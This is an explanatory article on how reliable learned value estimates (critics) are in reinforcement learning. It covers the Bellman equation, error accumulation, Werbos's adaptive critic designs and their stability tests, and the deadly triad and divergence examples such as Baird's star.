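# How reliable are learned value estimates for long-horizon planning?

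## What is a critic, and what does it estimate?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents contain a critic, which is a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation over the long run. A chess program uses a critic when it scores a position without playing the game to the end. A walking robot may need a critic to choose between postures several seconds before a fall.

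Agents use critics because there are too many possible futures to simulate. With two actions available at every step, there are about a million sequences of twenty steps and more than 10^30 sequences of a hundred. A critic replaces that simulation with a single number, and its accuracy limits how good the agent's choices can be.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position on a board or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. In each state the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number for that step. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which may involve chance.

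The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.35 to the return at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the return is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so 1/(1−γ) roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter to the return.

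Returns vary from run to run, and the value is their average. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterward. (Engineers who work on adaptive critic designs, an older line of the same research, write J for V and U for the reward.) The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is not clear how to get a policy from V alone. The agent would also need a model of where each action leads. With Q, it can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest Q value.

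A value is always defined for a particular policy. An icy bend has one value for a careful driver and another for a reckless one, even though the road and the rewards are identical.

To compute values, start from the return. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives the same relation between values:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

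Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over any randomness in the policy and the environment. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The equation for the best possible policy is the same except that it uses the largest result over the available actions instead of the policy's average over them.

### Three ways to find a value

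In a corridor of three states, A, B and C, each step leads one state forward. The step out of C ends the run and gives a reward of 1, and the other steps give no reward. With γ = 0.9, state C has value 1, B has 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A has 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

That calculation was dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. When states can lead back to one another, there is no last state to start from, so the method sweeps over all states repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the exact values. But the method needs every transition probability, every reward and an entry for every state, which nobody can supply for a robot that sees through a camera.

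Monte Carlo learning doesn't use the map. The agent runs its policy to the end, records the return that followed each state, and averages these returns over many runs. In the corridor, a single run gives all three values correctly because nothing is random. If the last step gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, the values would stay the same, but a single run would give A a return of either 0 or 1.62. After a hundred runs, the average would still typically be off by about 0.08. Longer tasks usually add more sources of chance, and the agent learns nothing until the run is over.

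Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. The agent moves from s to s′, collects r, and compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves V(s) part of the way towards the target r + γ V(s′). Training towards this target is called bootstrapping, because V(s′) is itself one of the critic's estimates. Temporal-difference learning uses sampled experience, as Monte Carlo learning does, and builds on its own earlier estimates, as dynamic programming does.

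In the corridor, let all estimates start at zero and let each update close the whole gap. The reward then travels backwards by one state per run:

| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In a corridor of a thousand states, the reward would take a thousand runs to affect the value estimate at the start. A common compromise is the n-step target, which adds up n real rewards and then uses an estimate for the rest.

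Bootstrapping also makes it easier to learn from data that another policy produced. Such data are called off-policy, while data produced by the policy under study are on-policy. Suppose the corridor's records come from a walker who, on reaching B, turns back to A half the time. The average return from A in those records is about 0.68, which is the correct value for the walker's policy (the behaviour policy). But suppose we want the value of always going forward (the target policy), which is 0.81. Plain Monte Carlo averaging gives 0.68 however many records there are. A critic that learns Q one step at a time can reach 0.81, because it keeps separate estimates for "forward" and "back" in B and can build its target from "forward" alone. This makes it possible to learn from old logs, human demonstrations and an agent's own earlier attempts, which is a large part of why bootstrapping is so common.

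### How an error travels

The process that carries rewards back to earlier states also carries errors back. If the estimate for C is fixed at 1.5 instead of 1, the estimate for B becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is 0.45 too high, and the estimate for A becomes 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215, which is 0.405 too high. The temporal-difference errors at A and B are then zero, so checking those two states alone would not reveal that both estimates are 50% too high.

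The effect of a single error shrinks by a factor of γ per step, but small errors made in every update accumulate. If each backup (the computation of one state's value from the next state's) adds a constant error b, the total error e in a state far from the end is b plus γ times the same total error one step later. So e = b + γe, which gives e = b/(1−γ). This is 10b at γ = 0.9 and 100b at γ = 0.99, where the first hundred backups contribute 63b. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) proves a corresponding bound for a method that alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. If each round adds an error of at most β, the accumulated error after t rounds is at most β(1−γ^t)/(1−γ).

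With b = 0.1 the corridor's estimates become 1.081, 1.09 and 1.1. The order is still right, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.019, so noise a tenth as large can now reverse their order. In a longer corridor no estimate would fall below 1, even fifty steps from the reward, where the true value is less than 0.01.

The worst-case error is larger when the critic has to fit its values by regression and choose the best action at the same time. Fitted value iteration does both in every round, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound on its error with three parts. The first comes from the starting guess and shrinks as γ^K over K rounds. The second comes from limited data and shrinks as 1/√n for n samples. The third comes from the inability of the chosen family of functions to represent the right answer. It is multiplied by 1/(1−γ)², which is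 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and more data does not reduce it. The bound is an upper limit and a poor guide to a typical critic's error.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured critics' errors on a task they built for the purpose, called "combination lock". The lock is a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the beginning, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained neural-network critics without discounting on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered the whole lock evenly, and compared a critic trained on ordinary one-step targets with one trained on 64-step targets. The two ended with similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap from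 the true values grew with distance from the goal.

Bootstrapping should produce that pattern because errors add up across backups. For a fixed policy, the gap between a state's true value and its estimate is the discounted sum of the average temporal-difference errors from that state onward. Without discounting, an average error of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 4,096 steps adds up to about 41. A 64-step target cuts the number of backups along the lock from 4,096 to 64. With γ = 0.99, it lowers the limit on the accumulated error from 100b to about 2b, if each backup adds the same error b as a one-step backup.

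Park and colleagues found that larger networks and lower learning rates brought little or no improvement on the lock, though they cannot rule out that some other setting would work. On simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, lengthening the targets, with nothing else changed, raised success rates on many tasks, although no method they tried mastered all four. Longer targets include the actions recorded in the data, so using them means assuming that those actions were close to the best ones over each short stretch.

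### Who relies on the number

An actor is a policy that learns from a critic. After each action, training makes that action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate for the state, and less likely if it turned out worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, shows that subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. Errors in V therefore only slow the actor's learning when V is used just for comparison, but they can push the actor in the wrong direction when V is part of a bootstrapped target.

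A planner, by contrast, uses the critic to estimate the rewards beyond the few steps it simulates. It tries out possible action sequences in a model of the environment, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and then adds the critic's estimate for the state in which the sequence ends.

The third user is an evaluator, who wants to know how good a policy is, often before anyone runs it. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a proposed treatment rule would do better than its doctors have, using only the doctors' records. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of a target policy from data that another policy produced.

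The same error can be harmless to one of these users and harmful to another. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every backup has the same effect as adding b to every reward. All values shift by b/(1−γ), so the actor and the planner make the same choices as before, but with γ = 0.99 the evaluator's estimate is off by 100b. If the task can end, the error can also change the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can leave a room and collect 1, or stay forever and collect nothing, with γ = 0.99 and b = 0.02. The estimates are 1.02 for leaving and 2 for staying, so the agent stays, even though the error in each backup is only 2% of the reward for leaving.

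### Reward, reward model and value

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. Reward covers a single step, whereas value also counts the rewards that follow. In the corridor, the reward for leaving A is 0, but the value of A is 0.81.

A reward model is distinct from a critic. Developers train it to supply a reward in the many tasks where the environment provides none. For language models, they typically show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a function that scores complete answers, giving the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one. The comparison determines only the difference between the two scores, so their absolute level has no meaning on its own.

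A critic for the same language model takes a half-written answer and estimates the score that the finished one will receive, given how the model currently writes. It is trained on returns that come partly from the reward model, so any fault in the reward model passes into the critic. Developers usually set γ = 1 here, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the whole answer counts. Without discounting, the limit b/(1−γ) no longer applies, and a constant error at each backup accumulates in proportion to the number of backups.

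Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to a wrong one, and the language model, starting from a certain half-finished solution, reaches a correct ending in three tries out of ten. The value of that half-finished solution is 0.3. More training may raise the success rate to eight out of ten, and the value would then be 0.8, although the text and the reward model are the same. A critic therefore has to be updated as its policy changes, unlike a reward model.

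Process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution, can also estimate values. The score is a value estimate if the training label for a step is the share of continuations that end correctly, but not if the label is a person's judgement that the step is sound.

So far the errors have been small, and the number b was given. Real critics have three faults that can produce much larger errors. Their estimates can diverge, growing without limit as training goes on. They can overestimate, because an agent that picks the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. They can also be biased by hidden variables, when something missing from the data influenced both the recorded actions and what followed.

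## How do adaptive critics work, and what flaws were found in them early?

In an adaptive critic, one neural network learns long-run values and another learns to act on them. Adaptive critics bootstrap, as temporal-difference learning does. Engineers used them to control aircraft, robots and other systems whose states and actions vary continuously. Paul Werbos, a researcher at the US National Science Foundation, found that critics he had designed could become unstable.

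### Two routes to the critic

In 1968 Werbos published a paper arguing that a machine could learn from rewards by approximating dynamic programming. Four years later he included a critic design in his Harvard thesis proposal. His committee told him to concentrate on backpropagation, the method for computing how a network's output changes with each of its weights and inputs. He published the critic designs between 1977 and 1981, as he recounts in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (1998).

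Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson came to critics from research on animal learning. The word "critic" comes from a 1973 paper by Bernard Widrow, and in 1983 the three used intuitive arguments to improve on Widrow's learning rule. Their controller learned to balance a pole using two neuron-like elements, one of which was a critic. The critic's rule was an early form of temporal-difference learning, which Werbos regards as a special case of his own method. Barto and Sutton took up the connection to dynamic programming after 1987, when Sutton came across one of Werbos's papers.

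### Three networks and the HDP rule

A full design has three networks: an actor, a critic and a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. For a fixed actor, and averaged over chance, Werbos's version of the Bellman equation is

J(t) = U(t) + J(t+1) / (1 + r)

Engineers write J for V and U for the reward. Here r is an interest rate, so γ = 1/(1+r). A rate of 1% per step gives γ ≈ 0.99, and r = 0 means no discounting. Werbos usually wanted r = 0 but used higher rates as a training aid. The rate starts high, which makes the problem short-term and easier, and is then lowered towards zero. In control work, U is often a cost, such as the squared distance from a target, and the actor is then trained to minimize J.

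In heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), the critic learns J itself. One update has four steps:

1. Observe the current state, R(t).
2. Get the next state, R(t+1), by waiting for it or by simulating it with the model.
3. Compute the error e = U(t) + γJ(R(t+1)) − J(R(t)), which is the temporal-difference error under another name.
4. Change the critic's weights W by ΔW = αe∇J(R(t)). Here α is a small learning rate, and ∇J(R(t)) lists how much the estimate for the current state changes with each weight.

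The weights also affect J(R(t+1)), so every update can change the target as well as the estimate. HDP nevertheless treats the target as a fixed number.

The actor learns from the slope of the estimated cost with respect to its action. Suppose the model is x′ = x + u, where u is the action, and the critic's estimate of the future cost is 2x². In state x = 3 the actor outputs u = −1, which leads to x′ = 2. The slope of 2x² at x′ = 2 is 8, and x′ rises by 1 for each unit of u, so raising u would add cost at a rate of 8. The actor therefore shifts its weights towards a lower u. If the action itself has a cost, the slope of that cost is added. Backpropagation computes these slopes through all three networks with about as much computation as running them.

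Werbos uses a fishery to show what the critic adds. Many adaptive controllers of the time minimised only the error at the next step. A manager who works that way and misses a monthly quota will fish harder the next month. This meets the quota but leaves fewer fish, so the following month requires still more fishing, until the stock collapses. A correct J would include the losses in those later months.

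### Learning the slopes

The actor uses only the slopes of J, and a critic can estimate the values of J accurately but get the slopes wrong. Suppose the true J is x and the estimate is x + 0.1 sin(20x). The estimate is never off by more than 0.1, yet its slope swings between −1 and 3 when it should be 1. Where the slope is negative, the actor would move in the wrong direction.

Dual heuristic programming (DHP) therefore trains the critic to output the slopes of J directly, one for each state variable. Economists call these slopes shadow prices, meaning the long-run worth of one more unit of something. To compute the target for a slope, DHP takes each slope of J at the next state and multiplies it by the effect that a small change in the current state variable would have on the corresponding next-state variable, including the effect of any change in the actor's choice. It then adds up these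 products, multiplies the sum by γ, and adds the slope of the immediate cost.

Take a state x that halves at every step, with cost x² and no discounting. From x = 3 the costs are 9, 2.25, 0.5625 and so on, which add up to 12. In general J = (4/3)x², with a slope of 8 at x = 3. The two kinds of target are:

- **HDP:** the cost now is 9 and J at the next state, 1.5, is 3, so the target is 9 + 3 = 12.
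- **DHP:** the slope of the cost is 6, the slope of J at 1.5 is 4, and a change in x now has half its size at the next step. The target is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.

Globalized dual heuristic programming (GDHP) fits both J and its slopes by minimising a weighted sum of their squared errors. In Werbos's form of GDHP, the network outputs J and the slopes come from differentiating it, so they always belong to a single function, whereas the slopes from a DHP critic may not. GDHP requires second derivatives, which made it hard to program. In *Adaptive Critic Designs*, Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997) describe what they believed to be the first successful implementation of GDHP.

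All three designs have action-dependent versions, whose critics take the action as an additional input. The critic in action-dependent HDP (ADHDP) estimates what reinforcement learning calls Q. How the estimate changes with the action can be computed directly from the critic, so the actor doesn't need a model to get it. Shannon's *Partial, Noisy and Qualitative Models for Adaptive Critic Based Neurocontrol* compares the designs by where they need a model. In the table, ADDHP is the action-dependent version of DHP.

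| Design | What the critic estimates | Model needed to train the critic? | Model needed to train the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP | J | No | Yes |
| DHP | Slopes of J | Yes | Yes |
| GDHP | J and its slopes | Yes | Yes |
| ADHDP | Q | No | No |
| ADDHP | Slopes of Q | Yes | No |

In experiments, DHP, whose critic learns the slopes, controlled better than HDP. Prokhorov and Wunsch trained both kinds of controller to make a simulated system with two inputs and two outputs follow reference signals. The root-mean-square tracking error was 0.68 with HDP and 0.32 with DHP. Another researcher later got a better result with HDP, though still worse than DHP's, so the original gap was partly due to tuning. On a real apparatus that balances a ball on a beam, DHP worked, but the HDP critic was too inaccurate to train an actor.

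DHP, however, depends more on the model. Shannon trained DHP controllers on the same two-input system and deliberately degraded the model's derivatives. The average error was 0.30 with exact derivatives, 0.40 with only their signs, and 0.53 when he added random noise between −1 and 1. A rough model was often good enough, but on a pole-balancing task even a little added noise could make training fail.

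### Werbos's two tests

Werbos wanted a controller that would stabilise any linear system that can be stabilised, without knowing the system in advance. As a first step he tested the critics alone, in a setting that removes most other sources of trouble. The state is a list of numbers x that changes by

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

The matrix A gives the effect of each variable on every variable one step later, and w is random noise. The cost xᵀVx and the critic's estimate xᵀCx are both quadratic in the state, and the matrix C holds the critic's weights. With one variable, these are Vx² and Cx². The correct weights satisfy C* = V + AᵀC*A. In the halving example, V = 1 and A = 0.5, so C* = 4/3.

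The critic can therefore represent the right answer exactly. The actor and the model stay fixed, the critic observes the whole state, and the learning rate can be as small as needed. Without discounting, noise would make the total cost infinite, so Werbos subtracts the average cost per step, which he assumes is known. If a critic fails under these conditions, its update rule is the cause.

The equilibrium test starts from the correct weights in a noisy system and checks whether the average update is zero. If it isn't, training moves the critic away from the correct weights.

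The stability test uses a system without noise. It requires that some quadratic measure of the errors in the weights never increase, whatever states appear in training. Each training example must be a genuine step of the system, but the examples can come in any order and with any frequency. Werbos compares this to learning from "a movie made by a devil", in which every short clip is realistic but the editor arranges the clips to do as much damage as possible.

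HDP, DHP and GDHP pass the equilibrium test but almost always fail the stability test. The main exceptions are systems with a symmetric A, where any two variables affect each other equally strongly. Few real systems are like that. For example, a rolling cart's speed changes its position, but on level ground its position does not change its speed.

A small system shows how HDP can fail. Let the state (x₁, x₂) become (3x₂, 0) at the next step, so both variables are zero after two steps, and let the cost be x₁² + x₂². The correct J is x₁² + 10x₂². Suppose the critic's weight on x₁² is 1.1 instead of 1, its other weights are correct, and training repeats a single step, from (1, 1) to (3, 0). The estimate for (1, 1) is 11.1 and the target is 2 + 1.1 × 9 = 11.9, so the error is 0.8.

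To close the gap, HDP raises the estimate for (1, 1), partly by raising the weight on x₁², which has nine times as much effect at (3, 0). Each of the four entries of C rises by αe, so the estimate rises by 4αe and the target by 9αe. With α = 0.1, the error grows from 0.8 to 1.2 and then to 1.8. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. In normal operation, the next step would be from (3, 0) to (0, 0). Training on that step too would pull the weight on x₁² back towards 1, if the learning rate is small enough.

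An obvious repair is to take the moving target into account. The update is then

ΔW = αe [∇J(R(t)) − γ∇J(R(t+1))]

This is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, because it counts the effect of the weights on both sides. Werbos calls such methods "Galerkinized", after a classical technique for solving differential equations, and reinforcement learning researchers call them residual-gradient methods. In the example, the full-gradient rule lowers the weight on x₁², and the error shrinks if α is small. Werbos proves that the full-gradient versions of HDP, DHP and GDHP pass the stability test in noise-free linear systems. But they almost always converge to the wrong weights when there is noise.

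### Why the full gradient gives wrong values

The fault also appears without neural networks. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. B then gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and the run ends after either one. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

The full-gradient method looks for the values that make the average squared error as small as possible. Half the runs go through B and half through C, so it minimises

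½(B − A)² + ½(C − A)² + ½(1 − B)² + ½(0 − C)²

Setting the slope for each value to zero gives A = (B + C)/2, 2B = 1 + A and 2C = A. The solution is A = 0.5, B = 0.75 and C = 0.25. The total squared error is 0.125 at these values and 0.25 at the correct ones, so minimizing it gives the wrong answer, and more data will not change this.

This happens because the average of a squared error equals the square of the average error plus the error's variance. At the correct values, the average error at A is zero, but the error on any single step from A is still 0.5 in one direction or the other. The Bellman equation allows this because it requires only that the average error be zero. Gradient descent on the squared error reduces the variance by moving the estimates for B and C closer together, which makes them less accurate. In HDP, a step from A changes only the estimate for A, so the estimates for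 B and C are learned from their own rewards and reach 1 and 0.

The error can be much larger when the effects of a state last a long time. Consider a single variable with x′ = ax + noise and cost x². The correct weight is C* = 1/(1 − a²), which is 1.33 at a = 0.5 and 5.26 at a = 0.9. Full-gradient DHP chooses C to minimise the average of (x − C(x − ax′))². By least squares, C is the average of x(x − ax′) divided by the average of (x − ax′)². If the states come from the system's long-run behaviour, both averages equal (1 − a²) times the average of x², so the method gives C = 1 for any a. This weight accounts only for the immediate cost, so at a = 0.9 the critic omits more than four fifths of the state's true effect on cost.

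Researchers already disagreed about which gradient to use, and Prokhorov and Wunsch side with the partial gradient of HDP in a footnote. They thought the full gradient, which Leemon Baird had proposed for reinforcement learning in 1995, was better suited to problems with a finite number of states. But the example with A, B and C has only three states, so a finite number of states does not prevent the full gradient's bias when transitions are random.

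### Two samples, or a forecast

The method removes the bias by drawing two next states independently and multiplying their errors instead of squaring one. The average product of two independent errors is the product of their averages, so the variance drops out. From A, the draws are B and B, B and C, C and B, or C and C, each a quarter of the time. At the correct values, the products are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, which average to zero, the lowest possible value. In an update, one draw supplies the error and the other supplies the gradient.

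According to Werbos, this two-sample method passes both tests, but it requires two independent continuations from the same state after the same action. A simulator can produce them by returning to a saved state, but the exact state of a patient or a physical robot cannot be restored. Recorded data rarely help, because a state made up of many continuous measurements almost never occurs twice. A learned model could supply the second continuation, but its errors would carry over into the critic's estimates.

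The method is also noisy. In the example, HDP does not change its estimates for B and C once they are correct, while the two-sample method keeps raising and lowering them after every visit to A, and these changes cancel only on average. In *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Werbos knew of only one earlier method that met his demands and found only one record of anyone implementing it. Danil Prokhorov had tried it for his doctoral thesis and got very poor results because of strong noise.

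Werbos proposed several alternatives, the simplest of which is HDP0. It trains a second model to make a single best forecast of the next state. HDP0 still computes the error e from the actual next state, but it computes the gradient of the target from the forecast. The forecast doesn't vary with the noise in that step, so the average update is zero whenever the average error is zero in every state, and the correct weights remain an equilibrium. Without noise, an accurate model's forecast matches the actual next state, so HDP0 is equivalent to full-gradient HDP and has the same stability. However, HDP0 needs an additional model, and Werbos left the proof for a complete system, with actor and model learning at the same time, to future work.

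### How much the stability test demands

Werbos calls the stability test extremely stringent, far stricter than practice requires. He chose it because it was a relatively easy place to start and methods that pass it should also be useful. A critic can fail the test and still be stable, since the test accepts only quadratic measures of the error. Werbos describes a system that stays bounded under every input sequence even though no quadratic measure proves it, and he suspected that HDP behaves similarly when A is nearly symmetric.

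Real experience also seldom resembles the adversarial sequence of states in Werbos's test. Werbos notes that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy had proved that temporal-difference learning converges when the training states occur as often as the system would produce them. Adaptive critics had also done well in simulations of missile interception and of cars on icy roads. But the test is easier than practice in one respect, because Werbos keeps the actor fixed. All three designs can also diverge when the policy greedily follows a changing critic.

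Later proofs also cover the actor, but under narrower conditions. Prokhorov and Wunsch cite a 1994 result by Steven Bradtke and colleagues for linear systems with quadratic costs. For these systems, an ADHDP critic with quadratic inputs converges to the optimal cost if it learns by recursive least squares, which updates the solution to the whole regression with each new observation. Werbos excluded such methods from his search because the computation they require grows too quickly for large networks that learn in real time.

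In *Complete stability analysis of a heuristic approximate dynamic programming control design* (2013), Sokolov, Kozma and colleagues, including Werbos, extended the analysis to ADHDP with neural networks that learn in all their layers. They proved that the errors in the actor's and critic's weights eventually stay within a limit. The proof assumes a noise-free system, a bounded reward and bounded optimal weights. It also requires the learning rates to stay below thresholds that depend on the networks' weights and activity throughout the run, so suitable rates are hard to choose in advance.

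Staying within a limit is weaker than converging to the right values, and the limit may be wide. Sokolov and colleagues calculate the limit from upper bounds on the weights and on several of the weight errors during training, so they partly assume the boundedness they set out to prove. In a simulation, their controller kept a pole within 0.4 degrees of vertical, while the task allowed 12 degrees. They describe stability in the general case as unsolved.

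ADHDP is still in use, and its training still sometimes diverges. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) used it to balance a simulated pole and to control a simulated spacecraft's orientation, and they analysed both converging and diverging runs in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*. They had to freeze the training states and targets to plot the critic's error as a surface over its weights, because both change with the policy during actual training.

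## Why can a critic's estimates grow without limit?

In Werbos's stability test, an adversary picks the training steps. But a critic can also diverge on ordinary data if the data includes some states more often than the policy would visit them. This can happen even when every reward is zero and the critic can represent the correct values exactly.

### Two states and one weight

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. γ is 0.99, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. Each state has a single feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The critic multiplies this feature by one weight, w, so its estimates are w and 2w. Both are correct when w = 0.

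Temporal-difference learning changes w by the learning rate times the error times the feature:

| Update at | Estimate | Target | Error | Error × feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | w | 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w | 0.98w | +0.98w |
| State 2 | 2w | 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w | −0.02w | −0.04w |

If training updates both states equally often, the average push is +0.47w. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 4.7% per update and about 99-fold in 100 updates. If training updates only state 2, w shrinks by 0.4% per update and approaches the correct value of 0.

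An update at state 1 raises w to bring the estimate closer to its target, but this raises the target almost twice as much as the estimate. Updates at state 2 lower w, but only weakly, because the error there is 1% of the estimate.

Kang gives 99% of the updates to state 1, which makes the push +0.97w. But w grows whenever state 1 receives more than about 4% of the updates. An agent leaves state 1 after one step and never returns, so if someone records many runs and stops each after 20 steps, state 1 makes up 5% of the records. That is enough to make a critic trained on them diverge.

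The growth also depends on a long horizon. With equal updates, w grows only if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the same critic is trained on the same data with γ = 0.8, w converges to 0.

### The deadly triad

The example combines function approximation (many states share a smaller set of weights), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad. The example has only one action, so only one policy is possible. The data still count as off-policy because the states occur with different frequencies than they would under that policy.

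Removing any one part fixes the example, but each removal has a drawback. Without function approximation, the critic stores a separate number for each state in a table. The estimate for state 2 then shrinks towards 0, and the estimate for state 1 follows it. But a table is impossible for Go, which has about 10^170 states according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, and it provides no useful estimate for a state the agent has never visited.

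Without bootstrapping, the targets are the observed returns, which are all 0. Each update then changes w in proportion to −w at state 1 and −4w at state 2, so w shrinks toward 0 no matter how often each state is updated. The drawback is that these Monte Carlo targets are noisy and available only after a delay.

An agent that gives up off-policy data can't learn from old logs or use off-policy evaluation. Exploration also becomes harder, because an agent that tries random actions learns the value of a policy that includes them.

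Each part is a matter of degree (Hanna, University of Wisconsin lecture slides, 2025). For instance, longer targets reduce bootstrapping. In the two-state example with equal updates, w still grows with 18-step targets but shrinks with 19-step targets.

### Baird's star

The two-state critic has fewer weights than states, but estimates can also grow without limit when a critic's weights can represent any set of values for the states. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) shows this with a problem that has six states and seven weights. States 1 to 5 are the points of a star, and each leads to state 6 at the centre, which leads to itself. All rewards are again 0. The estimate for each point is a shared weight plus twice a weight of its own. The estimate for the centre is twice the shared weight plus a weight of its own.

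Suppose the estimate for the centre starts much higher than the others, so that every point has the same positive error δ. One update at each point, with learning rate α, raises the shared weight by 5αδ and each point's own weight by 2αδ. Each point's estimate therefore rises by 9αδ. The centre's estimate rises by 10αδ, so at γ = 0.99 the target for the points rises by 9.9αδ, and the error grows. The update at the centre lowers the shared weight, but the error there is only 1% of the centre's estimate. If training keeps updating all six states equally often, the weights grow without limit. An agent moving through the star would spend almost all its time at the centre, and the updates there would prevent the growth.

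A common later version has seven states and two actions. The target policy always moves to the centre, while the behaviour policy does so one time in seven and otherwise jumps to a random point. To correct for the difference between the policies, the learner multiplies each update by the importance ratio, the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) gives this ratio as 7 for moves to the centre and 0 for all others. This weighting makes the average update in each state correct for the target policy, but it doesn't change how often each state appears, so temporal-difference learning still diverges.

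### What on-policy data guarantee

The frequencies matter even when both states of the first example are updated at once. With w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, and both targets are 1.98. The largest target is closer to 0 than the largest estimate, as it should be in dynamic programming. But the critic cannot output 1.98 for both states, because its second estimate is always double its first. If both states count equally, the least-squares fit is w = 1.188, which gives estimates of 1.188 and 2.376. The larger estimate is now above both targets, and every further round multiplies w by 1.188. A target network does not prevent this growth, as Kang notes, because each round already holds its targets fixed during the fit. If only state 2 counts, the fit gives w = 0.99, and w shrinks from round to round.

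In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved a theorem based on this observation. It applies to a fixed policy and a linear critic, whose estimate is a weighted sum of features. The training states must occur as often as they do in the long run under that policy. If the distance between value functions is averaged over states with these frequencies, computing the targets shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its original size, and fitting the critic to the targets can't increase it. Temporal-difference learning with suitably decreasing learning rates then converges with probability one.

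A critic can converge on a long task and still be far less accurate than its features allow. The theorem covers TD(λ), a family of methods that average over targets of different lengths. TD(0) uses only one-step targets, and TD(1) uses full returns. The final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weights could achieve with the same features. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for TD(0), about 11 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for TD(1).

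The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose estimates are not linear in their weights, or plain TD(0) on off-policy data. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most methods that treat the target as a fixed number can diverge with nonlinear critics or with off-policy data. However, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) gives a convergence result for chains in which each transition is as frequent in the long run as its opposite. The two-state example is not reversible, since state 2 never leads back to state 1.

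### When the policy follows the critic

The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but an agent that learns to act changes its policy as its critic changes. Two common methods of this kind are Q-learning, which builds its target from the highest estimate in the next state, and Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there. In *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore list simple problems on which the original forms of both methods fail to converge.

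Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, studied policies that are greedy with respect to the critic, meaning that they always take the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate for the next state. Their problem has three steps and no discounting. The agent starts at position x = 0 and chooses a number a to add to x in each of the first two steps. Each addition gives a reward of −ka², with k = 0.01 in the main example, and the last step gives a reward of −x². The best choice is to add 0 both times.

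The critic estimates the value as −0.01x² + w₁x plus a constant after the first action, and as −0.01x² + w₂x plus a constant after the second. Training can change the weights and the constants but not the −0.01x² term. The greedy first action is 25w₁, and the final position is 12.5w₁ + 25w₂. The agent therefore acts optimally when both weights are 0, but if w₁ is off by only 0.04, its first action is off by 1.

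Fairbank and Alonso then make w₁ and w₂ depend on two underlying weights, with w₁ = 10p₁ + p₂ and w₂ = −p₁ − p₂. Under DHP, whose critic learns slopes, each update changes these weights by

Δp₁ = α(117p₁ − 38.25p₂)

Δp₂ = α(189p₁ − 27p₂)

The matrix of these four coefficients has eigenvalues 45 ± 45.22i. The positive real part makes the weights move away from 0, and the imaginary part makes them circle it, so they spiral outward. Each turn of the spiral multiplies their distance from 0 by about 500. With a smaller α, each turn takes more updates, but the growth per turn stays the same. If training adjusted w₁ and w₂ directly, the eigenvalues would be −1 and −50.25 and both weights would converge to 0. As in the two-state example, the weights diverge because of how the estimates share them.

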